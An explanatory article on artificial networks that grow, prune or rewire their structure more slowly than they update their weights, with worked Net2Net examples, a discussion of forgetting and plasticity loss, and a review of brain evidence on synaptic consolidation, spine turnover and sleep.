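# Learning agents that change their own structure more slowly than their weights

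## Structure, parameters and two speeds of learning

A learning agent is a system that changes its behaviour in response to data or reward. In most modern agents, the part that learns is an artificial neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Training adjusts these weights, also called parameters, but does not change the agent's structure. The structure consists of the units, connections, modules or pieces of code and the way they are joined. A designer normally chooses it before training starts.

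Some learning agents change their structure as well as their weights, usually much less often. The idea goes back to about 1990. *Data Classification with Dynamically Growing and Shrinking Neural Networks* (2025) names the resource-allocating network and Fahlman and Lebiere's Cascade-Correlation architecture as early examples. In agents built around a language model, structure includes more than the network. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) attributes such an agent's behaviour to the model's weights and to the agent's source code, which includes its standing instructions and its means of calling tools.

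### The two loops

Training measures the error in a network's outputs as a single number, the loss. Gradient descent computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction.

Write the agent as a pair, structure *s* and parameters *w*. The fast process changes only *w*, at every step:

*w* ← *w* − η ∇L(*s*, *w*)

Here η is the step size and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The slow process runs once every *T* steps:

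(*s*, *w*) ← G(*s*, *w*, *h*)

G is the rule for structural change, and *h* is a record of recent training, such as how active each unit has been. G has to return weights as well as a structure, because a new unit's connections need weights.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units (units between input and output) and one output has nine parameters, counting a bias, or constant offset, for each hidden unit and for the output. Suppose one hidden unit has incoming weights 0.5 and −0.3, a bias of zero and an outgoing weight of 0.8. For the input (2, 1), its activation is 0.7 and it contributes 0.56 to the output. After 100 steps of ordinary learning, the slow process splits this unit in two. Both halves keep the old incoming weights, and each has an outgoing weight of 0.4, so together they contribute 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56. The network now has thirteen parameters but computes exactly the same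 function, and ordinary learning resumes.

An exact copy of a unit would be useless, because gradient descent would always change the copy and the original by the same amount. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (Jin and Li, 2026) therefore adds random noise to the new unit's incoming weights. The method can instead give the new unit fresh random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, which also leaves the output unchanged. The main experiments use a setting halfway between these two options, which alters the output slightly.

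Their system updates weights on every small batch of data and checks the structure every 100 updates. At each check, the rule divides a fixed budget among the units of a layer according to how heavily the layer above relies on each. It splits units with a high running score and removes those with a very low one. The running score averages over thousands of updates, so the structure changes more slowly than the interval of 100 suggests. With their settings, a unit that starts with a score of 1 and then falls completely out of use takes about 11,200 updates to reach the removal threshold of 0.05.

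Other systems time their structural changes differently. In *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth* (2026), a study of networks that decode brain recordings, a layer can widen every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A search on held-out batches determines how much of the proposed addition to keep, which may be none. A test like this, which a proposed change must pass before adoption, is called a gate. The procedure in *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation* (2026) trains a network of fixed depth, estimates which stretch between layers contributes the most error, and inserts a layer there. It repeats this as long as the loss on held-out data keeps improving.

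That last arrangement comes close to full timescale separation, in which the structure changes so slowly that the weights nearly settle between structural steps. This separation matters because each structural step changes the problem the weights are trained to solve. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes this point in general terms and concludes that designing the two processes together is more delicate than designing either alone.

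### Capacity

The capacity of a structure is how rich a set of functions it can represent across all settings of its weights. One exact measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that can be placed so that the structure can produce every possible assignment of two labels to them.

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider a learner that labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points plus, minus, plus. Degree 2 makes that pattern possible, and in general degree *d* gives a VC dimension of *d* + 1. Raising the degree enlarges the set of functions available to the learner, while switching training methods changes only how the learner searches that set.

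A second measure is the amount of information stored. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimate that current language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. On that estimate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold between 1.5 and 3 megabytes.

High capacity does not guarantee that training will use it. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) separates capacity from its use by comparing a network's current loss with the lowest loss its structure could achieve on the task. The difference measures a failure of learning, and any error that remains at the best possible weights comes from the structure.

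### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. Marek and colleagues trained a language model with 2 million parameters on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, in that order. As the model learned each task, its accuracy on the previous ones collapsed. The model uses the same weights for every task, and the loss for a new task doesn't penalize errors on the old ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a model's weights before they release it. Deployed systems therefore mostly avoid the problem by not learning at all.

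A model's performance can fall even when it still has the knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented biographies and then only on biographies of new people. Recall of one old set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and later declined slowly. Someone who tested the model only when recall was lowest could have concluded that the facts were erased, when the model had mostly lost access to them.

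Loss of plasticity is a different failure, a declining ability to learn new things after long training. According to *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a network with this problem often does worse on a new task than a randomly initialised network given the same amount of training. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for it in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary). They trained each model on eight languages in rotation. After every full rotation they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, but larger models took longer to decline. The decline began after the first rotation for the two smallest models and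 only after the seventh for a model with 83 million parameters.

It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Most experiments switch tasks abruptly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks keep their plasticity longer when the change is gradual. But abrupt switches cannot be the whole explanation, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline when they trained on an unchanging mixture of languages.

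An agent that keeps learning needs stability, meaning that it retains what it could do before, and plasticity, meaning that it can still learn. These conflict in what is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, because protecting old weights restricts new learning and letting them change puts old skills at risk. Marek and colleagues doubt that the conflict is inherent. In their four-task experiment, forgetting disappeared once the model also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, a technique known as replay. Replay could not overcome a lack of capacity, however. A small model pretrained on 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter could improve without this loss. Adding units increases capacity, but so does starting with a larger network, which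 requires no structural change during learning.

### Three degrees of self-modification

Self-modification is a change to an agent made by a process that is part of the agent. It has three degrees, which differ in where the decision to make the change is made.

**A designer's fixed rule.** An engineer writes the rule for structural change, and the system applies it during training. All the growing networks described so far work this way, including Jin and Li's. Their rule runs continuously and has no target size, but people choose the budget, the thresholds and the interval between checks.

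*Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) uses small neural networks as a rule for adding and removing an agent's connections. One takes the states of two units and gives the probability of connecting them. Another takes the state of an existing connection and gives the probability of deleting it. These states depend on activity and reward, so the wiring responds to experience. An agent can begin life with no connections. An evolutionary search tuned the rule over 10,000 generations on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but the rule stays fixed during each agent's life. Because the rule can act at every time step, the system has no built-in interval *T*, and the speed of structural change depends on the probabilities the evolved rule gives.

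**The agent's own choice.** Here the agent proposes a change, evaluates it and decides whether to adopt it. The theoretical model is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite serves its goal better. A related practical example is Andrej Karpathy's set-up, described in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), in which a coding agent may edit a training script, including the network's architecture and training method, but not the data preparation, running time or evaluation. This is only partly self-modification, since the network in the script need not be the agent's own and the agent does not control the evaluation. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* applies a stricter standard to parameter changes, counting them as autonomous only if the agent also controls the choice of data, the trigger for an update, the training procedure and the validation.

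Most existing systems rely on a designer's fixed rule. Jin and Li find that methods for growing and pruning networks typically follow a schedule, quota or target size that the designer chose. Liu and van der Schaar reached a similar conclusion about language-model agents in June 2025. One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It sets its own goals and writes its own new skills as code, but the loop it uses to acquire them never changes. Liu and van der Schaar accept that humans start every such system, and they distinguish systems by who makes the decisions during learning.

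### Absent, or only switched off

The line between structure and parameters is partly a convention, as masking shows. A mask is a table of ones and zeros, one for each connection, by which the network multiplies its weights. A connection with a zero entry has no effect, although its weight is still in memory. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), gradient descent trains the weights, and a separate rule periodically resets the mask so that only the largest weights have an effect. For a layer with 200 connections and a density of one quarter, the rule keeps 50 connections and masks the other 150.

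A connection can keep learning while it is switched off. Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024), in *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity*, built a network for recognising images in which each group of hidden units receives 78 active connections from 784 inputs. The other 706 connections are silent and transmit nothing, but the network still records how often the units at their two ends are active together. Every 500 training steps, the slow process compares the silent connections with the active ones and replaces an active connection with a silent one if the silent one's record is sufficiently better. The newly activated connection therefore starts with an up-to-date weight. Jin and Li test a different arrangement, in which an unused unit goes dormant with its weights frozen and is reactivated if the network would make enough use of it again.

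A network that grows inside a fixed allotment of memory can therefore be treated as a larger network of constant size with many of its weights held at zero. Jin and Li's main experiments reserve room for 768 units in each layer, so a full network of that size could compute anything their network computes. The two still differ in practice, because gradient descent can move a weight away from zero, but only the slow process can reopen a connection that a mask has closed. Leaving out a unit also reduces computation, but it saves memory only if the system discards the unit. Jin and Li therefore count computation and memory separately.

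### Where views divide

If a large enough fixed network contains all the smaller ones, structure may not need to change at all. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose learning at several speeds without adding units to the core model. An agent would immediately store recent experience in a separate memory, and occasional updates would later incorporate it into the core model's weights. They base the idea partly on memory consolidation, in which the brain gradually stabilises recent learning.

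Researchers who want structure to change have not agreed on how slowly it should change. The systems above range from allowing a change at every time step to making one change per full round of training, and their designers mostly chose the interval by trial and error or for convenience.

Researchers also disagree about whether the designer or the agent should decide how the agent's structure changes. Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed, human-designed loops to fail as an agent meets new kinds of task and the assumptions built into the loops stop holding. But an engineer can inspect a fixed rule before it runs, which is much harder to do with edits that an agent has not yet invented.

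Checking performance on withheld data before accepting a structural change will catch changes that plainly do harm. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent can pass a series of such checks and still end up with a structure too complex to train reliably on its data, so they also limit its capacity. Neither safeguard tests whether the agent still has the aims and restraints its designers gave it.

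## How the brain consolidates memories and rewires itself

Advocates of fixed structures and advocates of changing ones both cite the brain as a precedent, but they cite different processes. Dorovatas and colleagues draw on memory consolidation, while Ravichandran and colleagues draw on structural plasticity, in which the brain forms and removes connections.

One neuron passes signals to another at a synapse. A synapse's strength corresponds roughly to a weight in an artificial network, and the pattern of synapses corresponds to the network's structure. Synaptic consolidation, systems consolidation and structural plasticity can all make learning last, but they change different things and take different amounts of time.

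Synaptic consolidation stabilises a change in a synapse's strength over several hours. Activity can strengthen a synapse within minutes, but the change lasts only if the cell makes new proteins, according to the October 2026 review *Rewiring of adult neural networks* by Fauth, Lu and colleagues. The same two neurons stay connected throughout, so in an artificial network this would be a change to a parameter. Synaptic consolidation is the starting point for mathematical models of synapses whose internal processes run at several speeds.

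Systems consolidation involves whole brain regions and takes weeks to years. A new memory depends on the hippocampus, a region deep inside the brain. Later, the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, can support the memory without the hippocampus.

Structural plasticity changes which neurons are connected. Researchers usually study it by counting dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on a neuron's receiving branches (dendrites) where most excitatory synapses sit. Fauth and colleagues distinguish creating and removing synapses from changes in the shape of an existing synapse, which tend to accompany changes in its strength.

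Systems consolidation can involve rewiring. *The mysteries of remote memory* describes an experiment by Restivo and colleagues in which spines became denser in the hippocampus for recent memories and in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the neocortex, for old ones. However, the main theory of why systems consolidation happens does not depend on rewiring.

### Why a fast learner needs a slow one

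That theory, complementary learning systems, comes from *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995). It starts from the observation that damage to the hippocampal system disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. The hippocampus therefore seems to play a part in storing memories without being their permanent store. McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores a memory first and that the neocortex gradually acquires its own version.

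Their explanation for why the neocortex doesn't learn quickly by itself comes from artificial neural networks. These networks learn the structure that many experiences share if they are trained on each item gradually, mixed in with other items. A large change to fit one new item would disturb the weights that hold this structure.

A single unit with three inputs can illustrate how learning one memory damages another. Memory A switches on inputs 1 and 2 and should produce an output of 1. Memory B switches on inputs 2 and 3 and should produce 0. Starting from zero, training on A alone gives the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), which reproduce A exactly. Training on B alone then moves them to (0.5, 0.25, −0.25), which corrects the output for B but lowers the output for A to 0.75, because both memories use input 2. If training alternates between A and B, the error on A shrinks by a factor of four in each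 round, and the weights approach (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), which give the right answer for both.

Small steps also matter, because individual experiences vary. If a learner moves its estimate halfway towards each new experience, the latest one determines half of the estimate. Moving only 1 percent of the way effectively averages over roughly the last hundred experiences, which is better for finding general patterns. But a learner this slow retains almost nothing of an event that happens once, so the brain also needs a fast learner.

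The fast learner has to avoid interference in some other way. O'Reilly and Norman, in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, point out that far fewer neurons fire at once in the hippocampus than in the neocortex, which reduces the overlap between memories. If each memory activates a random 20 percent of the cells, any two memories share 20 percent of their cells on average. With 1 percent active, the overlap falls to 1 percent. This effect is called pattern separation. Because the memories share few cells, they contain little information about what the events had in common, so the hippocampus cannot replace the neocortex.

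During replay, the hippocampus reinstates a recent memory in the neocortex, and each reinstatement changes the synapses there a little. As McClelland and colleagues describe it, this mixes new memories with others and fits them into what the neocortex already holds. Replay thus turns a single event into many training examples, spread among examples of other things.

Much of this replay takes place during sleep. In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, González, Sokolov and colleagues simulated the neocortex and the thalamus, a region that exchanges signals with it. Training the model on a new memory damaged an old one, but simulated sleep immediately afterwards reversed the damage and strengthened both memories. Replay changed the synapses behind the old memory so that overlapping groups of neurons could store the two together. The simulation shows only that the mechanism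 can work. Designers of artificial sleep phases have tried to use the same idea.

The theory of complementary learning systems, often cited in support of agents that learn at two speeds, describes fast and slow changes in synaptic strength. An engineer could implement both with two networks of fixed structure, one with a large step size and one with a small one. The theory is therefore a precedent for slow weights and replay, but any case for changing the structure needs other evidence.

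### Watching the adult cortex rewire

That evidence comes mainly from imaging the same spines repeatedly in living mice. In *Long-term in vivo imaging of experience-dependent synaptic plasticity in adult cortex*, Trachtenberg, Chen and colleagues (2002) fitted a window in the skull above the barrel cortex, which processes signals from the whiskers. They imaged neurons there daily for eight days and less often afterwards. About 20 percent of spines disappeared from one day to the next, and new ones replaced them. Of 1,224 spines on seven cells, 60 percent lasted at least eight days, and about half of all spines survived for a month.

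To check whether new spines form synapses, Trachtenberg and colleagues examined four spines less than a day old under an electron microscope, and two had clear synapses. They also trimmed every other whisker on one side of the face, in a chessboard pattern. Spine turnover did not change significantly over the first 24 hours but rose after two to four days, while spine density stayed constant. By then, neurons whose main whisker had been trimmed had become more responsive to the intact whiskers around it. They suggest that spines contact possible partners, perhaps at random, and that activity stabilises the useful contacts.

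Researchers disagree about how much spine turnover is normal. The same issue of *Nature* carried Grutzendler, Kasthuri and Gan (2002), *Long-term dendritic spine stability in the adult cortex*, whose title suggests less turnover. Gan's group later found that about 86 percent of spines in the barrel cortex of adult mice survived for five months, whereas Trachtenberg and colleagues saw half survive for one month. Trachtenberg and colleagues removed a piece of skull and used mice aged 6 to 10 weeks, while Gan's group imaged through the bone and used four-month-old mice. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

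Xu, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories*, taught one-month-old mice to reach for a seed with one forelimb. Within an hour of the first session, 10.6 percent of the spines in the relevant part of the motor cortex were new since the day before, compared with 4.7 percent in untrained mice. Spine formation did not increase in mice that reached for seeds too far away to grasp, or in mice that practised but failed to learn, so movement alone did not cause the increase.

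Over the following days the trained mice also lost more of their old spines, and by day 16 their total had returned to the level of the untrained mice. Of the spines that formed during the first four days, 42.3 percent were still present on day 120 in mice that had trained for 16 days, compared with 13.5 percent in untrained mice. When trained mice returned to the task after four months, they performed well on the first day and grew no extra spines. A new task, handling strands of pasta, did produce extra spines, but 95.6 percent of the surviving spines from the first task remained. In these mice, new learning used mostly new connections and left most of the old ones in place, as designers of growing networks hope to do.

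Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, trained mice to run on a rotating rod that gradually sped up. Two days of training increased spine formation, while running a similar distance on a slowly turning rod did not. A mouse's skill on day 7 correlated closely with the number of spines that had formed in the first two days and were still present (*r* = 0.93), but not with the total number of new spines (*r* = −0.13). Skill also correlated with the loss of existing spines (*r* = 0.94), so removing connections may matter as much as adding them.

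Yang and colleagues estimate that two days of learning leave a mouse with about two million new spines that last until the end of its life, or about 0.04 percent of all its spines. This estimate depends heavily on extrapolation, because it assumes a lifespan of 36 months and uses fitted average lifetimes of 73 to 80 months, while the researchers could follow only a few new spines for long. In the motor cortex, two of 42 new spines survived for three months.

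That survival rate of about 5 percent is far below the 42.3 percent that Xu and colleagues found after an even longer interval. Training time may partly explain the difference. Yang and colleagues trained their mice for two days, compared with 16 in the other study, and they found that longer training made new spines more likely to last. The tasks and counting periods also differed. It seems that learning first produces many candidate connections and that continued practice determines how many survive.

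Other work partly confirms these findings. *Deficit in Motor Training-Induced Clustering, but Not Stabilization, of New Dendritic Spines* reports the same increase in new spines after one day of training and the same stabilisation over eight days. It compared the trained half of each mouse's brain with the untrained half and, unlike Xu and colleagues, found that fewer old spines disappeared after the first day. In *Rapid spine stabilization and synaptic enhancement*, young finches with higher spine turnover before they heard a tutor's song later imitated it better. Higher turnover before learning may give an animal more options to select from.

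All of this evidence is correlational. *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines* describes a more direct test by Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues. One day after training mice, they used light to shrink the spines that learning had enlarged, and the mice lost the skill. This shows that the skill depended on those spines. But shrinking a spine also weakens its synapse, so the experiment cannot establish whether the skill depended on the connections existing or on their strength.

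### Does sleep prune or build?

If learning keeps strengthening and adding synapses, something has to counteract the growth. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed in 2003 that sleep does so. According to their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, synapses become stronger overall during waking, and sleep weakens them so that the brain can go on learning. In *The New York Times*, Zimmer (2017) summarised the idea as sleeping to forget some of what we learn each day.

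Changes in both strength and number offer some support. Using electron microscopy, de Vivo and colleagues found that the contact area between spines and incoming fibres in mouse cortex shrank by 18 percent on average during sleep. *Plasticity during Sleep Is Linked to Specific Regulation of Cortical Circuit Activity* notes that the shrinkage was uneven and spared the largest contacts, which would protect the strongest memories. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* describes a study by Maret and colleagues, who found that mice had a net loss of spines during sleep and a net gain while awake, with the number stable over 24 hours. The mice were adolescents, though, and the balance may differ in adults.

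Critics argue that sleep also builds connections. NYU's *Sleep Promotes Branch-Specific Formation of Dendritic Spines after Learning* reports that mice that slept after learning a motor task grew new spines on particular branches of their neurons, and that different tasks produced spines on different branches. The neurons that were active during training became active again during non-REM sleep (the stages without rapid eye movements). When researchers disrupted this reactivation, the new spines did not form, according to Science in the Classroom's *Sleep*. *Sleep deprivation causes memory deficits by negatively impacting neuronal connectivity* (Havekes, Park and colleagues, 2016) reports that lost sleep harms connectivity in the hippocampus, which fits poorly with the theory that staying awake leaves the brain with too much connection.

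Li, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *REM sleep selectively prunes and maintains new synapses in development and learning*, found that during REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, the motor cortex of mice both lost some recently formed spines and strengthened others. The pruning made it easier for new spines to form when the mice later learned another task. Pruning can also be part of learning itself. *REM sleep promotes experience-dependent dendritic spine elimination in the mouse cortex* cites evidence that learning to fear a sound increases the loss of spines in the frontal cortex.

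Sleep can reduce the total number of synapses while a few specific ones grow. But the results count against a strong version of the homeostasis hypothesis, in which sleep only weakens or removes synapses. They suggest that sleep selectively removes most of the recent candidate synapses and keeps a few. An artificial agent that only scaled down all its weights at night would lack this selectivity.

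### How much a choice of partners can store

Rewiring could increase how much a brain can remember. Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda (2004), in *Cortical Rewiring and Information Storage*, argued that the choice of which neurons to connect can itself store information. Suppose a neuron has 100 possible partners within reach but can maintain only ten connections. The number of ways to choose ten partners from 100 is

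C(100, 10) ≈ 1.73 × 10¹³,

and log₂ C(100, 10) ≈ 44 bits. Each connection therefore accounts for about 4.4 bits before anything sets its strength. To hold the same amount in the strengths of ten fixed connections, each synapse would need about 21 levels that the cell could reliably tell apart. Giving each chosen connection just two possible strengths would add another ten bits, for a total of 54.

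This advantage depends on having many more possible partners than connections. With 20 possible partners, the choice of partners holds about 17.5 bits, and with ten it holds none. The advantage also depends on connections being scarce. A neuron that could maintain all 100 connections, each with two possible strengths, would hold 100 bits without any rewiring. Scarcity is realistic for the brain, since synapses take energy to maintain, but less so for an artificial network that masks its unused connections and still keeps them in memory.

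The 44-bit figure is also an upper limit. A random choice of partners stores nothing about experience, so some process has to select partners according to what the animal has learned. *A theoretical framework for learning through structural plasticity* (Tiddia, Sergi and Golosio, 2024) models such a process. Its network has two groups of 100,000 neurons, and each neuron in the second group receives about 5,000 connections from the first. When both neurons in a connection are highly active, the connection becomes stronger and permanent. At regular intervals, the rule removes all connections that have not become permanent and replaces them with random new ones.

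This rule protects old memories because permanent connections can never weaken or disappear. But each one leaves fewer connections free for new learning, so a network of fixed size will eventually run out. Tiddia and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Knoblauch and colleagues, in which sparse networks that rewire can store at least as much as densely connected ones. That model's capacity is still limited, and Fauth and colleagues explain that it resists catastrophic forgetting because learning stops just before the network reaches that limit.

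### Where the analogy fails

The adult brain rewires within a large-scale structure that hardly changes. Trachtenberg and colleagues followed 125 dendritic branches for between 8 and 32 days and saw none appear or disappear. A new spine can connect only to fibres that already pass nearby. Larger branches can grow or retract after major disturbances, such as the loss of their inputs, but Fauth and colleagues report little such remodelling under normal conditions. The total number of synapses is also fairly steady. Tiddia and colleagues cite data showing that synaptic density in the human cortex peaks at one to two years of age, drops during adolescence and stays roughly level from age 16 to 72.

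Artificial networks that add layers or keep getting wider therefore have no close counterpart in the adult cortex. The adult cortex is more like a network with a fixed number of connections that it can reassign, such as the one Ravichandran and colleagues built.

Some parts of the adult brain do gain neurons, at least in mice, but this can harm memory. In *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy*, Akers and colleagues (2014) increased the production of new neurons in the hippocampus of adult mice after the animals had learned something, and the mice became more likely to forget it. A plausible explanation is that the new cells disturb existing circuits as they connect to them. Jin and Li's option of setting a new unit's outgoing weights to zero prevents any such disturbance at first, though later training can still change what the network does.

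Rewiring is not always the slower process in the brain. Xu and colleagues found new spines within an hour of training, and Fauth and colleagues cite experiments in which spines appeared within minutes of strong stimulation. Systems consolidation takes far longer, even though complementary learning systems theory explains it through changes in connection strength alone. The brain is therefore a poor example of timescale separation. Connections form quickly, but selecting the ones that will last takes days or weeks.

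Larger spines tend to have stronger synapses and to last longer, so a connection's strength affects its chance of survival. Brief, strong stimulation can add synapses between neurons that are active together, which makes them still more likely to be active together. Over longer periods, activity often has the opposite effect. According to Fauth and colleagues, blocking activity for more than eight hours makes neurons grow spines, and prolonged high activity makes them lose spines. But some studies find that inhibition causes spine loss, so this balancing seems to hold only within limits.

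### What rewiring is for

It is not obvious how memories survive if connections keep changing. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* notes that what determines a spine's lifespan is only partly understood. Spines in the hippocampus typically last for weeks, about as long as episodic memories (memories of particular events) last in mice, according to Neuroscience News' *Synapses Last as Long as the Memories They Hold*. This is consistent with the hippocampus storing memories temporarily, but it does not explain how some memories last for years.

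Fauth and colleagues discuss several ways a memory might survive as synapses are replaced. A core of stable synapses might hold the memory while others come and go, but the researchers doubt that this can explain everything. Two neurons might also share several synapses, so that the pair stays connected when individual synapses are lost. Or a memory might belong to a group of neurons that remains strongly connected as a whole, even as the links within it change. In that case, many wiring patterns could produce the same memory. Choosing among those patterns would store nothing useful, so the real gain in storage would be less than 44 bits per neuron.

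Fauth and colleagues disagree with modellers who treat a missing synapse as one of zero strength and see no need to study structural plasticity separately. They argue that this equivalence need not last, but conclude that nobody clearly understands how, or how much, rewiring changes the way adult brains process information. Nobody can yet predict exactly where or when a synapse will form or disappear. Synapse turnover continues even when researchers block neural activity, and some of it may not serve learning at all.

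The claim that rewiring increases memory capacity or reduces forgetting still rests largely on simulations, because current methods make it hard to test. Researchers can map all the connections in a piece of brain at one moment, or follow a small number of spines for weeks, but they cannot follow the wiring of a large circuit as an animal learns. Most imaging covers excitatory synapses on spines, and much of the evidence about mechanisms comes from animals or cultured cells. Fauth and colleagues leave open whether the slowness and apparent randomness of rewiring have advantages of their own.

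## The case for growing, pruning and rewiring the network

Engineers who grow or rewire artificial networks have a practical argument that does not depend on the brain. A designer has to choose a network's structure before training begins, but an agent that learns for years will meet tasks that nobody foresaw, so the chosen size and wiring will probably be wrong for part of that time. These engineers therefore think structure should change with experience, as the weights already do.

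The argument is clearest for network size. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, describe a lifelong learner as a system whose training set keeps growing. While data are scarce, a small network is the better choice because it takes less computation to run and is less likely to overfit. Later, the same network may be too small to make full use of the data. Mitchell, Menzenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Expanding Neural Networks*, accept that a designer could instead start with a network big enough to make a poor solution unlikely. They object that this size is hard to predict, so in practice the designer uses far more units than the task requires.

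A network is limited by its fixed number of inputs and outputs as well as by its size. A network built for four sensor readings and two possible actions cannot take on a task with six readings and three actions. In *Structurally Flexible Neural Networks*, Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2024) call the networks used to control agents "structurally rigid", because training fits each weight to one position in one structure. They instead evolve a few kinds of neuron and synapse that work in any arrangement. One set of these building blocks could learn three simple control tasks with different numbers of inputs and outputs. Each agent starts life with a random pattern of connections, which then stays fixed, so the experiment does not test whether changing the pattern would help.

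### Growing without starting again

Enlarging a trained network without losing what it has learned is harder than building a larger one from scratch. Cascade-correlation, which Fahlman and Lebiere published in 1990, protects earlier learning by freezing each hidden unit's incoming weights once the unit is installed. The network starts with no hidden units. When training stalls, the procedure trains a new hidden unit until its output correlates with the remaining error, then installs it. Each new unit also receives the outputs of all the earlier ones, so it can build on them. Chen and colleagues object that performance drops after each addition until the network has adapted to the new unit, and that the old units cannot adjust to work better with the new ones.

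Net2Net avoids both problems by making the enlarged network compute the same function as the old one. To widen a layer, it copies randomly chosen hidden units along with their incoming weights, then divides each unit's outgoing weights by its number of copies, counting the original. In the earlier example, this turned a weight of 0.8 into two weights of 0.4.

The arithmetic of gradient descent shows why exact twins are useless. Take half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for a unit's outgoing weight is the output error times the unit's activation. For an incoming weight, it is the output error times the outgoing weight times the input on that connection, provided the unit is active. In the example, the incoming weights were 0.5 and −0.3. For the input (2, 1), each twin had an activation of 0.7 and the output was 0.56. If the right answer is 1.06, the error is −0.5, and both twins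 have the same gradients:

- outgoing weight: −0.5 × 0.7 = −0.35
- first incoming weight: −0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = −0.4
- second incoming weight: −0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.2

With a step size of 0.1, both outgoing weights rise to 0.435 and both pairs of incoming weights move to (0.54, −0.28). The two units are still identical, so their next gradients will be too, and they will always behave as one unit even though the network is larger.

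Chen and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the incoming weights of every copy except the first. If noise raises one twin's first weight to 0.51, its activation becomes 0.72. The gradients for the two outgoing weights are then about −0.344 and −0.354, so the twins start to diverge. The noise also changes the output slightly, from 0.56 to 0.568. It is unnecessary if training already includes enough randomness, as it does with dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Splitting the outgoing weight unevenly, into 0.5 and 0.3, would also separate the twins, without changing the output. The gradients for their first incoming weights would then be −0.5 and −0.3.

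Net2Net can also add a layer. The new layer starts with a weight of 1 from each unit to its counterpart and 0 everywhere else, so it passes on its input unchanged. This works for rectified linear units, which replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, because applying that function twice has the same effect as applying it once. It does not work for logistic (S-shaped) units, because the added layer would distort the signal again.

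Chen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They first trained an image-recognition network with about 30 percent of the usual parameters in most layers, then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million further training steps, while a standard network with random initial weights needed about 5 million to match it. Growth therefore saved time for anyone who already had the small network, but the resulting network was no more accurate. They also grew networks deeper and wider than the standard one, and these set a new accuracy record of 78.5 percent. Because they did not train networks of those sizes from scratch, the record is not evidence that growing was better than starting large. In all these experiments an engineer decided when to enlarge the network, and the dataset never changed.

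### Deciding where to grow

An agent that grows by itself has to decide when to add a unit, where to put it and what weights to give it. Mitchell and colleagues compared nine earlier methods and found that most made these decisions separately or left some to the designer. Several methods wait until the loss stops falling before they add a unit. This may mean the network is too small, but it does not show which layer needs another unit.

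Their own method uses one score for all three decisions. It starts from the list of errors that the network makes on its training examples. Small changes to the existing weights can correct some of these errors but not others. The score, η, measures the correctable part:

η = (1/*N*) ‖P(*e*)‖²

Here *N* is the number of examples, *e* is the list of errors, and P keeps only the part of *e* that changing the weights can correct. The double bars denote length, so the formula squares the correctable errors, adds them up and divides by *N*.

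Suppose a network's output is too low by 3 on one example and by 4 on another, and its weights can change only the output on the first example. The reachable part of the error is (3, 0), so the score η is 9/2 = 4.5. Adding a unit that also affects only the first output leaves the score at 4.5, even though the unit's gradient is not zero, because the existing weights can already make the same change. Adding a unit that affects the second output raises the score to (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, so the method chooses that unit.

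Half of η estimates how far the loss could fall. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples, it starts at 6.25. Adjusting the existing weights could reduce it by 2.25, and adding the second candidate would let the weights reduce it to zero.

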